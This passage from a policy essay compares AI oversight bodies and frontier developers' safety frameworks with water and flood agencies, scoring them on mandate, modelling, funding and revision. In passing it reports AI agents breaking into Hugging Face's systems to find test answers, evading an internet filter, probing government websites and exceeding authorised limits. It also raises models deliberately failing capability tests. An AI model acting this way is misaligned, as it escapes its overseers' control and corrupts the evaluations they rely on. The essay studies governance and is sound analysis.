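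However, outsiders cannot easily follow the reasons for a change. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm the two organisations' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman was not satisfied and pressed the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November. Under ISO's rule, reviewers vote on whether a text is still useful, but no measured event forces them to reopen it, and the rule does not fund research between reviews.

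The three bodies do no better on modelling than the testing institutes, largely because of how they work. A committee writes down practices that its members already accept, and it needs broad agreement to publish them. Simulations comparing a staged release with a licensing rule would produce a disputed ranking of policies instead of an agreed practice. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards also requires clear wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce. An instruction to restrict a model if rival developers are far behind would meet neither requirement.

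The international committee is drafting texts on how to test AI systems, measure their performance and report incidents. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST programme that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas.

### Should measurement come first?

Defenders of the standards bodies can reply that nobody can build a shared policy model until people agree on how to measure AI. Suppose two laboratories test the same model on the same hacking task. It succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts. One laboratory allows a single attempt and reports 20 per cent. The other allows ten attempts and counts any success, so if the attempts are independent, it reports

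1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, or 89 per cent.

If a government had set a trigger at 50 per cent, only one of the two laboratories' results would have led it to act. A standard that fixed the number of attempts would remove the contradiction. NIST's consortium is working on this kind of problem. One of its groups looks for gaps in evaluation methods, and another prepares "zero drafts", early versions of standards that NIST gives to private committees to save them time. AISI, which has promised details of new international standards, could also contribute its testing experience.

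The reply is convincing for triggers, because a trigger needs one agreed reading. It is a weaker reason to put off modelling, since analysts use robust decision making when people dispute the inputs. They could run the policy model with both figures. If staged release beat licensing either way, the disagreement would not matter for that decision. If the ranking changed, they would know which measurement to settle first. Waiting for a measurement standard would also take until the end of 2032 if work began in December 2026 and lasted the European average of six years.

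## Frontier developers and their own safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote their own safety framework, and each company decides for itself when a model has reached a threshold and when to change the framework. A frontier developer can rewrite its safety rules in weeks, while the first European AI standard took 41 months to gain legal effect.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

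Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Under it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They must inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Neither body normally has to approve the decision, but both must if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as risky. The board also approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, and the trust can demand an outside review of a risk report.

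The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its public release. Its wording on the advisory group is looser, stating that the group "may" review these decisions.

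Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". The third version, of September 2025, added one for harmful manipulation. When a model reaches a level, councils inside Google review the company's response. Before releasing the model, the company writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but this does not make their safety policies legally binding in full. Anthropic addresses the law in a separate compliance document. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blog post by thezvi, reports that AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained to Amodei that this document is weaker and has no binding rules on models the company uses internally.

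The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has even less legal force. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and a company that left would break no law. On the first test, the frameworks and the accord are weak evidence of a mandate, though the companies have far more practical power over their models than any government body.

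### What only the developers can see

Developers have the models, the computing power and the records of how their own staff use AI. They can test a model months before its release, and they can test models they never release. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments and reach the live internet.

In 2026, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, METR, saw some of this material during an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of its models' progress and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express'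 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that staff using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it is much weaker evidence than the scores.

The public cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material but not what it was. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster.

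On 12 September Amodei promised permanent access to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's, so that they could check safety measures, report incidents and assess models during training. Secondo Piano News' *L'AI fa paura, freniamo* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the idea but believes that the companies have withheld full employee-like access to protect trade secrets.

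Even with these advantages, the companies seem to have published no simulation of how their policies would perform in different futures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses present models, with claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low" and arguments for them. Anthropic also forecasts how future models will score, but it redacted those forecasts from METR's findings. Even if published, capability forecasts would be only one input to a comparison of policies.

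In November, Anthropic adopted a rule that a new frontier model must wait 14 days before the company uses it to improve later models, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in an essay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Even a simple calculation could be useful for comparing these waits. If building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 generations of models in a year, each improving the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four.

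Suppose outside reviewers need 45 days to check each generation. If building one takes 60 days, they can keep up under any of these rules. If building takes only 20 days, a 14-day wait gives them 34 days and they fall behind, while a 60-day wait gives them 80. The longer wait lets them keep up in both cases, but the delay is unnecessary if building stays slow. Anthropic may have done calculations like this privately, and it has much better data for them than any government.

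### Safety spending and competition

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish a yearly safety budget that outsiders could compare with its revenue, so the evidence on their safety spending is fragmentary. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects by November and was moving more than 100 others.

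Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year. If each of the 100 extra people cost $1 million a year, the total would be $100 million, or about 0.15 per cent of that revenue. Safety work probably costs much more than this, since it also uses computers that could otherwise serve customers or train models.

Frontier developers have plenty of money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). That is about 8,000 times what Congress gives CAISSI in a year. But none of this money is reserved for safety, so a chief executive can increase the safety budget in a month and cut it just as fast.

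Staffing is equally hard to verify. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). A public agency would normally have to show such a change in its budget or staffing figures.

Competition makes it harder for developers to be cautious. Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Computing power is also scarce, and computers that OpenAI uses for monitoring can't serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for its GPT-6 Astra model was straining its capacity. Altman told staff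 that month that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, but agreement could be difficult.

Anthropic's shares, which had recently fallen below their offer price of $83, rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, the day it announced a delay to its next model. There was no obvious sign that investors punished the company for the delay, but one morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly as other news could have moved the price.

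### Nine versions of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, along with a change log that gives reasons for most of the changes. Few public agencies explain their revisions so regularly. The table lists the main changes.

| Version | Change | Direction | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | Looser | Evidence that teams were rushing |
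| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Tighter | Concern about future risks |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for models that help state weapons programmes | Tighter | Revised view of the threat |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | Revised view of the threat |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to hold back models without adequate safeguards | Looser | Competition |
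| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tighter | Accountability |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can demand an outside review | Tighter | Accountability |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated AI research | Looser | Difficulty of defining it |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Complete risk reports for at least 200 staff, instead of all with regular clearance | Looser | Secrecy as the company grows |

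Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and concluded that more time would produce better tests. This evidence for the longer evaluation interval was about the company's workload and did not show that models had become safer, just as late standards did not show that high-risk AI systems in Europe had become safer.

In version 2.2 of its safety framework, dated 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers. It first applied the standard to a model eight days later, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the dangers did not depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. That may be right, but a company that relaxes a rule just before having to meet it cannot expect outsiders to take its reasons on trust.

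Competition drove the most important change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 2 committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, but left it some discretion by promising that if the required safeguards were not ready, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Version 3.0 replaced the commitment with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic reasoned that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, those rivals would set the pace and the world could become more dangerous. This was a prediction, as the policy concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

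Anthropic still commits to a delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures while its own are worse. In the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and some are careless, the policy leaves the decision open. Version 3.1 of the policy added only that the company remains free to pause.

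In return, version 3.0 brought more disclosure. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the company can use the report to warn that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even if it goes ahead itself. The public safety goals have also had some effect. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal system that would match all the outside participants in its reward programme at finding ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October. This goal does well on the fourth test because its target, deadline and result are all public.

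OpenAI has revised its framework less often. The original version, from December 2023, covered persuasion as well as weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. The April 2025 version dropped persuasion and allowed OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable protection. Both changes loosened the framework, the second explicitly in response to competition. OpenAI announced another rewrite in August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In response to the break-in, OpenAI is making its practice stricter by adding monitoring and demanding better evidence that models behave as intended.

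### Did a threshold change any decision?

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a threshold changing what a developer did. OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for it to halt development of any model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, Reuters reported. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold for cyberattacks. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and kept the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

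The Critical threshold therefore changed OpenAI's safeguards and who could use Astra's full capabilities. It delayed some work by weeks but did not stop the release. OpenAI also seems to have designed many of the necessary safeguards after the model had come close to the threshold. This is as if the invented town's council had started designing the higher wall when the water had already reached the trigger, and had been lucky that its lead time was short.

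The causes of the other decisions were more mixed.

| Decision in 2026 | What prompted it | Role of a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August: OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Partial |
| September: OpenAI pauses more training and testing of its most capable models | Agents getting past their limits | None apparent |
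| September: OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Failures in internal safety tests | None apparent |
| November: Anthropic delays its next model | Higher safety standards that it set itself | Possible |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, describes the August pause as part of a shift of resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the pause. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. According to the Press Trust of India, it paused again after 20 September, when an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked this later pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

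OpenAI dropped a release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. This was a failure of behaviour, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's framework mostly concern what a model is able to do. OpenAI still acted on a test result before any harm to the public, as a good trigger is meant to ensure, but outsiders do not know what result would have been good enough for release.

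Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard these levels are to set. One way to reach it is for progress to double because of AI, meaning that a year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before. Suppose more computing and better methods normally make a model's effective training nine times larger each year. Doubling the rate would then mean

9 × 9 = 81 times in one year.

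Version 3.4 also excludes cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have halved without AI tools and the tools restored it to the old pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met.

In August Anthropic estimated that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed that threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. In the example above, that would mean growth of about 76 times a year instead of 81, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards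 thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Acting on expectations makes sense because benchmark scores rise only after the research is finished, but it also makes the decision hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic made the announcement in a filing for the share sale, and Zinner found no separate notice in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. American law penalises companies for misleading investors, which may explain why the filing was so forthcoming.

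The policy's plan for this threshold includes more security research, complete logs of AI development and thorough tests of models' behaviour, but it does not require a pause. Twenty days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company wanted a higher standard of safety first. The threshold may have influenced him.

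### Self-revision at speed

The companies' best argument is that rules written in advance go out of date quickly. Anthropic found that its early testing methods became obsolete as research advanced, and it could replace them without waiting for a legislature. A single EU-style four-year review would have covered all nine versions of its policy. Developers also know more than any regulator about models that only they have used. In August and September, OpenAI paused work within days or weeks of learning about a problem.

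Amodei adds that a careful company can make its competitors more careful. He argues that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, other companies want to copy it. Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators, made soon after Anthropic's, fits this account. But a less careful company can have the opposite effect, since OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to loosen its safeguards if a rival's are weaker.

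Critics reply that a plan its owner can rewrite is not a commitment. thezvi points out that a company could write a risk report that meets every formal requirement and reveals little, and that an audit changes nothing unless someone can act on it. The history of Anthropic's policy strongly supports the critics. The company kept the promises that took staff time and brought bad publicity, but withdrew the one that could have made it fall behind its competitors. It later delayed a model, which shows that it will sometimes accept that risk, but only when its own leaders choose to.

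Public plans can also fail in this way, as Louisiana's did when the governor's appointees cancelled the Mid-Barataria diversion. But an outsider could compare that cancellation with a law that required the board to carry out its plan. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable text for the decision due in January. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safety and security. He and the Responsible Scaling Officer can make the decision without the approval of Anthropic's board or trust, unless the argument about competitors plays a major part.

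## Which AI bodies come closest, and how far the comparison holds

The scale below gives each body 0, 1 or 2 on each of the four tests, to rank a testing institute, a standards committee and a company against a flood agency. A body earns points for what it must do and has done, and none for plans it has announced but not started.

| Score | Mandate | Modelling capacity | Funding stability | Revision cycle |
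|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No legal instrument sets its duties, or the body can rewrite them itself | It measures the present or writes norms, and has published no comparison of policies | Somebody decides the amount afresh every year, or can cut it at will | It has no plan, or no date or trigger for reviewing one |
| 1 | A legal instrument gives it duties or powers, but it lacks either a duty to plan or the power to carry out most of the plan | A documented model compares options, but for part of the problem or in only a few futures | It has money for several years, or income of its own, but a large part is exposed to cuts or falling revenue | It has a review date, but has completed no scheduled review that outsiders can follow |
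| 2 | A law requires it to plan, and it or its parent department can carry out most of the plan | A documented model compares policies for the whole problem in many futures, and the results influenced a decision | Law reserves money for its purpose for at least one full planning cycle | It has a fixed date, research in between, and a completed review whose reasons outsiders can trace |

The scores in the next table are judgements, and a reader who knows one of these bodies well could reasonably change some of them by a point. California represents the state regulators because its law has been in force longest.

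| Body | Mandate | Modelling | Funding | Revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclamation | 2: must set long-range criteria and can order Lower Basin cuts | 2: simulations of many futures influenced the 2026 limits | 1: dam revenue is fairly secure, but drought money has run out | 2: rules expired on schedule and a public study explains the new ones | 7 |
| CPRA | 2: statute requires a plan and tells the board to carry it out | 1: detailed model, two scenarios | 2: constitution reserves a coastal fund | 2: legal deadline, four published editions | 7 |
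| Environment Agency (Thames) | 1: statutory national strategy, patchy powers over wall owners | 1: closure model changed a date but covers only the barrier | 1: ten-year promise that ministers can change | 2: scheduled reviews moved three dates | 5 |
| EU AI Office | 1: strong powers over developers, no duty to write a plan | 0: tests and benchmarks | 1: long-term EU budget, no reserved share | 1: dates in law, most reviews still to come | 3 |
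| European standards committee | 1: formal request from the Commission, no power to enforce | 0: writes agreed practice | 1: sales and EU grants, with sales under threat | 1: five-year reviews, confidential papers | 3 |
| NIST (risk framework) | 1: law requires the framework, but using it is voluntary | 0: writes guidance | 0: yearly vote in Congress | 1: review due by 2028 | 2 |
| California's emergency office | 1: must collect reports, and the Attorney General can sue | 0: counts incidents | 0: ordinary state budget | 1: another department's yearly recommendations start in 2027 | 2 |
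| ISO/IEC committee | 0: no government mandate | 0: writes agreed practice | 1: subscriptions and sales | 1: votes on each standard every five years | 2 |
| AISI | 0: ministers can change its job by announcement | 0: evaluations | 1: several years' money, which ministers can cut | 0: no plan or timetable | 1 |
| Frontier developers | 0: each company writes its own framework | 0: no published simulation | 0: no money reserved for safety | 1: yearly review under California law, but most changes come when the company chooses | 1 |
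| CAISSI | 0: no statute | 0: evaluations | 0: yearly appropriation and a short loan | 0: no plan, and it has stopped publishing | 0 |

The scale measures how well suited a body is to planning over many years, and a body with a low score can still be useful. AISI scores 1, yet the prime minister listened to its warning in November.

### Three ways to rank them

Reclamation and CPRA have the highest total scores, with 7 each, followed by the Environment Agency with 5. The EU AI Office and the European standards committee score highest among the AI bodies, with 3 each. Adding the scores assumes that strength on one test makes up for weakness on another, which is doubtful. For example, secure funding does not help a body choose between policies it cannot compare.

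Ranking by the weakest score removes that assumption. All three water agencies score 1, and all eight AI bodies score 0 because each has a zero on modelling capacity. The AI bodies differ only in how many zeros they have. The EU AI Office and the European committee have one each, NIST, California and the ISO/IEC committee have two each, AISI and the developers have three each, and CAISSI has four.

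The remaining method includes only bodies that score at least 1 on mandate. This excludes AISI, CAISSI, the ISO/IEC committee and the frontier developers, which together do most of the testing of advanced models. The EU AI Office and the European committee still rank above NIST and California.

Under every method, each water agency ranks above all the AI bodies, and no AI body ranks above the two European ones. Changing a single score does not alter this. If the AI Office scored 2 on mandate because it can order a recall, its total would rise to 4, still below the Environment Agency's 5. A generous marker might give Anthropic 2 on revision because it publishes its reasons for changing its policy, but that would only bring it level with NIST. The order in the middle is much less certain, since the ISO/IEC committee ties with NIST by total but drops out when a mandate is required.

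Of the two European bodies, the AI Office arguably comes closer to the water and flood agencies because, unlike the committee, it can make a company act.

### Which water agency each one resembles

The EU AI Office is most like Reclamation. Both have legal power over some parties but little over others whose cooperation they need. The Interior Secretary can cut deliveries to Arizona but not to Utah, and the Commission can fine Anthropic but cannot overrule an American export control. In both cases, political leaders decide whether to use the power.

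CAISI also resembles Reclamation, but only in that it sits inside a federal department, where a new administration can remove staff or change priorities. The frontier developers resemble Reclamation in that they control the equipment. They decide what to release, much as Reclamation's staff decide when to open the gates.

The Environment Agency has the most counterparts among the AI bodies. The European standards committee sets requirements that others must meet, just as the agency sets heights for flood walls that mostly belong to others. NIST's framework and the national flood strategy are both required by statute, and both recommend methods to bodies that make their own decisions. The ISO/IEC committee, like the agency, reviews its work every five years. AISI, like the Thames plan, exists because ministers approved it, and relies on careful measurement and other people's goodwill.

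California is closer to Louisiana. In both states an agency reports or proposes, and the legislature has the final say on changes.

### Similar agencies that failed

Choosing three water agencies because people admire their plans is a poor way to find out what makes planning work, since it leaves out agencies with the same features and a bad record. The definition of success used here makes this worse because it includes whether a body funded and revised its plan, and two of the four tests measure much the same things. Successful agencies will therefore score well on those two almost automatically.

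Australia's Murray-Darling Basin Authority is a good test of the objection. The federal Water Act of 2007 created the authority and required it to write a plan, reviewed every ten years, for rivers that four states and the Australian Capital Territory share. The authority had detailed river models, and the government committed about A$13 billion. On this scale it would probably score about as well as Reclamation.

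The Murray-Darling Basin Authority's 2012 plan aimed to return 2,750 billion litres of water a year from irrigation and other uses to the rivers. In January 2019 a South Australian royal commission concluded that politics rather than science had determined this figure, and that the authority had ignored climate projections. The authority denied acting unlawfully. South Australia is at the downstream end of the river and had an interest in a larger figure, but the finding is still serious because it suggests that an agency can have the features and still let politics override its models.

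New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina had a different kind of failure. The US Army Corps of Engineers was building the city's flood defences under a 1965 law. It designed them for a storm meteorologists had defined in 1959, and kept that standard after the meteorologists revised their estimates. Congress funded the work year by year. The defences were still unfinished in August 2005, when several canal walls collapsed under less water than they were supposed to hold. The Corps had a mandate, but would have scored 0 on funding and revision.

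The best reply to the objection is that the four features make long-term planning possible but do not ensure that it succeeds. The Murray-Darling case supports this reply, as do the deadlock on the Colorado and the cancelled diversion in Louisiana, where the agencies both score 7. A high score is therefore weak evidence of good results. A low score is more informative, because a body that has never compared two policies in a simulation cannot use simulation results to revise its choice. These few cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate. That would require choosing water and flood agencies without regard to reputation and scoring them before looking at what happened to their plans.

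### Hazards that react to the plan

The Thames plan does not affect how fast the sea rises at Southend, but AI developers and governments change their behaviour when a rule appears. A company that expects strict duties above 10^25 training calculations can train a model just below that level. OpenAI's framework allows it to loosen safeguards if a rival's are weaker, so one company's revision can set off another's. In September the White House asked American companies to withhold models from AISI, and the British government had no plan for that.

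Models can also react to being tested, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for a test's answers at Hugging Face. This weakens any trigger that relies on evaluations, a problem that triggers based on tide gauges don't have.

Part of the objection oversimplifies water planning. Water users respond to rules even though rivers do not. Nevada sued over the new framework, and the Upper Basin states have refused to volunteer cuts. Owners of London's flood walls can wait to see whether the Environment Agency will pay. Robust decision making also grew out of war simulations, where the main problem is an opponent who reacts. Analysts can treat each likely reaction as another uncertainty and look for the reactions that make a plan fail.

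It is sometimes simple to correct for a developer understating its model's capability. Suppose a government wants to act when models can complete 20-hour cyber tasks, and fears that a developer could make its model look half as capable as it is. A model that can complete 20-hour tasks would then appear able to complete only ten-hour tasks, so the government could set its trigger at ten hours. If capability doubles every four months and the developer is honest, the government would act four months early.

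This works only when planners can estimate the most that deception could distort the result. If a model can recognise a test and fail it on purpose, the true figure could be almost anything, and no adjustment to the trigger is safe. The objection therefore weakens the case for triggers more than the case for simulation. It is the most serious objection to the comparison, because water agencies have little experience with gauges that the hazard itself can influence.

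### Planning without control

Reclamation operates the dams it plans for, but AISI and CAISI control no models, and the standards bodies cannot make anyone follow a standard. It is therefore unclear what a plan from one of these bodies would contain.

Flood agencies do not control the sea, however. They plan the defences that protect people from it, and often do not own most of those either. The Environment Agency looks after only a minority of the Thames walls, and Louisiana needs federal permits for much of what it builds. Similarly, a British AI plan could cover hospitals, power networks and the government's own computers, over which ministers have far more influence than they have over OpenAI.

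The reply works well for harms that a defender can block, such as cyberattacks on known targets. It is weaker for a model that its own developer can no longer control, because nobody knows what the equivalent of a flood wall would be. In that case, limits on development would matter much more, and only the developers and a few governments can impose them. The developers have that control but have published no simulation of how to use it, so control alone does not produce planning either.

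### Eighteen doublings in one planning cycle

The pace of change is where the two fields differ most. METR, the non-profit that studied Anthropic's research, measures AI progress by the length of software task that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which it predicts an AI agent will succeed half the time. If this horizon doubles every four months, the number of doublings in a planning cycle of m months is m ÷ 4, and the horizon grows by a factor of

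2^(m/4).

If the length of task that AI models can manage doubles every four months, it doubles 18 times during Louisiana's six-year planning cycle, a factor of 262,144. A model that could manage one-hour tasks when the legislature approved a master plan would have successors that could manage tasks of about 131 working years when the next plan was due. It is hard to say what such a task would be, which is a reason to distrust the extrapolation.

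Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, gives the four-month figure as the trend on METR's original chart. But in January, METR (2026) put the original trend at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's figures from its updated test suite. The horizon took 196 days to double over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but only 131 days if the count starts in 2023. The confidence interval runs from 162 to 223 days for the slower rate and from 107 to 161 for the faster one. The next table uses the four-month figure and these two.

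| Review cycle | Doublings at 4 months | Doublings at 131 days | Doublings at 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's definitions, 1 year | 3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Reclamation's operating rules, 2 years | 6 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Full review of the EU AI Act, 4 years | 12 | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| ISO standards, 5 years | 15 | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Louisiana's master plan, 6 years | 18 | 16.7 | 11.2 |
| Full update of the Thames plan, 10 years | 30 | 27.9 | 18.6 |

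Even at the slowest of these rates, the horizon would grow more than 2,000-fold between one Louisiana plan and the next. Anthropic comes closest to keeping up, having revised its safety policy about once every four months.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend lines to tasks that take a skilled person a working month of 167 hours or a working year of 2,000 hours. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours and presents its dates as an extrapolation, not a forecast. A similar calculation, starting from a 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months, reaches a working month after 14 months and a working year after 28. If the horizon doubles every 196 days instead, it reaches a working year after about three years and nine months. All of these dates fall within one six-year cycle.

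The starting point is doubtful because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in task lengths could cut the 50 per cent horizons of the best models by about 30 per cent, though it could not rule out any cut from zero to 60 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 30 per cent cut delays every later date by only two months, and a 60 per cent cut by a little over five.

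The range for a single model can be much wider. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. He concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up in early 2026 was real.

The full title of METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reflects the same worry, adding that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

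It is also unclear whether every doubling represents the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why tasks longer than today's limit of about 30 hours should follow the present pattern, so a projection over 18 doublings is very fragile. They do not dispute the exponential growth METR has observed so far.

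METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a program can score them automatically, that they involve no other agents, and that few require using a limited resource sparingly. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with data from inside the companies. At 80 per cent reliability, he puts the horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The benchmark-based figure is 33 times OpenAI's. That gap equals five doublings, or 20 months, if both grow at the same rate, but Naam finds that the real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October.

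OpenAI's own figures look less flat. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, which suggests that the length of task they could handle at a 23 per cent success rate at least doubled in seven months. Naam's measure requires much higher reliability, and progress on it may well be slower. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's estimates of its own work.

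Forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January, Cotra (2026) guessed that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within two months a model reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she judged her forecast much too conservative. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from the same period, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR saw no important obstacle to Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

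The water agencies' best answer on speed is that a plan's review date is not the only time anyone acts. Reclamation repeats its projections every month in winter and can change releases between plans, and the Thames Barrier closes on a forecast of the next tide. Triggers also work at any speed, provided that planners compare the lead time with the rate of change. In the invented hospital example, with its danger level of 40 hours and lead time of 18 months, METR's rates would put the trigger at

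40 ÷ 2^(18/4) = 1.8 hours

at four months a doubling, and about 5.8 hours at 196 days.

Over the same 18 months, the sea at Southend rises by about 5 mm at its recent rate, so a flood planner can set a trigger very close to the danger level and still have time to build. An AI planner has to act when models can do less than a twentieth of what would cause the harm, and when many people will reasonably doubt that the harm is coming. The reading may also be wrong, since the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, or over 14 months at the four-month rate. Uncertainty about what models can do today could therefore take up most of the time the hospitals need.

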